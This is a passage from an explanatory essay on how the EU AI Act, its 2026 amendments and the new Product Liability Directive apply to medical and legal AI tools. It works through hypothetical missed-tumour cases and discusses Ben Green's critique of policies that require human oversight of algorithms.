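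A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, even if people ask it about chest pain or an eviction notice. The classification depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness would probably count as a medical device and be high-risk. Developers therefore have good reason to say their products are not doctors, although advertising that suggests otherwise could undermine the claim.

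A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool takes on the developer's legal duties. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the original developer must then help by sharing documents and known failures and by giving technical access. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores this restriction would have to meet its new duties without the developer's help.

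### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

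| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, including the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI |
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices and other regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

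Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind any maker or hospital. Some tools may remain exempt for much longer, because the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The exemption includes new copies of the same type and model. If a tumour detector first goes on sale in July 2028, a private hospital could buy a new copy in 2031 and neither article would apply. Public hospitals may have to comply by 2030, if they count as public authorities. The exemption could also discourage makers from improving an old design.

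Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. The amendments did leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but the delay, combined with an exemption for older systems, has a real effect on patients whose hospitals use those systems.

Two other changes may weaken oversight. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so for medical devices, a hospital could still have to provide competent overseers even if the maker's duty to build a system they can oversee is reduced. The amendments also softened a general rule on training, so that organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches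 a particular level.

### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, gives an injured person a right to compensation. The AI Act gives no such right. A maker is liable if its product was defective and caused the harm, even if the maker took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

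The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A company that releases a system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is a practical answer to Matthias's responsibility gap, because an injured person can win compensation without proving that anyone could have predicted the error. A company can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence.

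People injured by software often can't show what went wrong inside it, so the directive helps them in two ways. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court must also presume a defect in certain situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
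- The product malfunctioned obviously, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
- Proof would be excessively difficult, for example because of the technology's complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The court can also presume, on similar grounds, that the defect caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot limit its liability in its terms of use, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 limit would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

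Under the directive, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. They cannot claim for property used only for work or data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim. The directive would therefore not have helped Nippon Life, which wanted to recover its own legal costs.

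The exclusion of financial loss matters most for legal advice. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and the tenant loses an €8,000 claim against a landlord, the tenant can't recover the money under the directive. A lawyer who made the same mistake could owe the tenant that money under national law. For people who consult only AI, the directive could replace some of the compensation that a doctor's malpractice insurance provides, but almost none of what a lawyer's insurance provides.

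The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules can still cover an AI system released earlier if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

### A tumour that the hospital's software missed

Suppose a woman has a mammogram at a hospital whose AI tool went on sale in late 2028, so both laws apply. The tool marks the scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees after looking at it for 30 seconds. Eighteen months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan. The patient needs more severe treatment than she would have needed at the time of that scan, and her losses come to €200,000.

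Under the AI Act, the authorities could examine whether the maker told radiologists about the tool's weaknesses and whether the hospital gave them enough training and support. Any fine would go to the state. But if the maker had broken Article 14, the patient could ask the court to presume that the tool was defective. She couldn't make this argument about an older tool that the Act exempts, although she might be able to rely on a breach of medical-device law instead.

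A single missed tumour does not prove a defect. If the tool misses ten cancers in every 100, and good radiologists miss more, a court might well find the tool as safe as the public can expect. The patient's case would be much stronger if the maker had concealed its own tests showing that the tool missed 30 in every 100 cancers among women with dense breasts. She would probably learn of those tests only through disclosure. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her the harsher treatment, or that this was likely and full proof was excessively difficult.

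The radiologist's agreement would not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Under the European Union's directive, a third party's mistake does not lower a maker's liability for a defective product. Even if a court thought the radiologist half to blame, the patient could claim the full €200,000 from the maker, which could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. This is more favourable to patients than the US learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker can protect itself by warning the doctor. In the EU, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

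The maker could still argue that it sold the tool for use with a radiologist, and that the two together were safe enough. However, courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including when their concentration lapses. The AI Act names automation bias, so the maker could hardly call it unforeseeable.

Her claims against the hospital and the radiologist would depend on national negligence law. The hospital could have deleted the logs by the time she sued, because the AI Act requires it to keep them for only six months and she learned of the tumour after 18 months. Other rules on medical records may require longer storage. If she sued only the maker, the directive's disclosure rules would not oblige the hospital to hand over anything.

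### The same tumour and a chatbot at home

Now suppose the woman finds a lump and asks a general chatbot about it. The chatbot tells her it is almost certainly a harmless cyst, and she waits 18 months before seeing a doctor.

The AI Act's oversight rules would not help someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice. The chatbot is probably not high-risk, and Article 26 places no duties on people who use AI for personal purposes. Nobody has to check the chatbot's answer before the user acts on it. The Act does apply to developers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but for an ordinary chatbot their main duty to users is to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

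Her chances under the directive are better, though uncertain. It covers products even when a company supplies them free of charge. If the developer is based outside the EU, she may also be able to claim against its importer or representative in the EU. A notice saying that the chatbot is not a doctor would not be a complete defence. A court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so one successful claim over a model could help other people injured by it.

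The developer's best argument may be that the directive excludes information. The directive treats software as a product, but not the content of digital files, such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

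A developer could argue that its chatbot's answer is also just wrong advice. But a journalist wrote the column and the newspaper only carried it, whereas a chatbot's software produces the answer itself. The directive covers software because it can cause damage when it runs. That seems to favour the patient, but the point will remain unsettled until a court rules.

Her own conduct could also reduce the award. The chatbot might have told her to see a doctor if the lump persisted. If a court held her 40% responsible for ignoring that advice, she would receive €120,000 of her €200,000. The court might ask to see her conversations with the chatbot. In the hospital, she had no reason to question the result, so the maker would have little basis for seeking a reduction.

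### The liability proposal that the Commission withdrew

The EU had planned another law for claims that the directive does not cover. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants could have used it against a hospital as well as a maker, for any type of loss that national law recognised. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

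With the proposed AI Liability Directive withdrawn, the national laws of the 27 member states govern careless use of AI and most financial losses. A client whose lawyer files invented citations can still sue for malpractice, but EU law does not make the case easier to prove.

The proposal would have helped clients and patients less than its name suggests, because it was not meant to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake. The woman whose radiologist agreed with the tool would therefore probably have gained nothing from the proposal. Her harm is easy to trace to the radiologist's decision, but it is harder to prove that the decision was negligent if most radiologists would have trusted the same tool.

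### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people cannot. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify flawed or controversial algorithms. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, because blame for an error can fall on the person who was supposed to catch it.

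Suppose a tool misses ten of every 100 tumours, which a hospital considers too many, but the seller points out that a radiologist will check every scan. Radiologists might catch eight of those ten, leaving two patients with a missed tumour, or catch only two, leaving eight. The promise of oversight makes the purchase look equally safe in both cases unless someone measures how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch.

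Working conditions can make that number worse. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (reproduced in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Green would allow human oversight of algorithms, but would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to rely on it. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

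A hospital could test its radiologists with planted errors, as Utah could test its reviewers. It could give the radiologists scans with known tumours that the tool had missed. If they missed many more of those tumours with the tool than without it, the hospital would have to change how they use the tool or not buy it.

Green was criticising the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which the EU later strengthened. The proposal mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority only in its introductory notes, whereas Article 26 of the Act makes them a binding requirement. This is an improvement, but it regulates who does the checking rather than how well they do it, and a radiologist who meets all three requirements can still miss a tumour.

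Oversight can be worthwhile even if it doesn't catch every error. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, and waiting for perfect reviewers would not have made anyone safer. This is a good argument for the Swedish arrangement. It also supports Green's approach, since the trial provided the kind of evidence Green wants institutions to produce first.

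Outside government, Green's proposal would make patients wait longer for useful tools, because proof takes time. Public approval makes sense for software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits or goes to prison, because those decisions use the state's power over people. For a tool that reads scans, a medical-device regulator or a hospital's own safety committee could judge the evidence faster and probably better. A hospital could also start with a small trial and expand it only if the radiologists catch enough errors.

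The new directive partly addresses Green's concern about blame, since a maker cannot reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming the radiologist who approved the result. But it does little about many of the government decisions Green had in mind. Someone who wrongly loses a welfare benefit because an official approved an algorithm's mistake has usually suffered a financial loss, which the directive does not cover.
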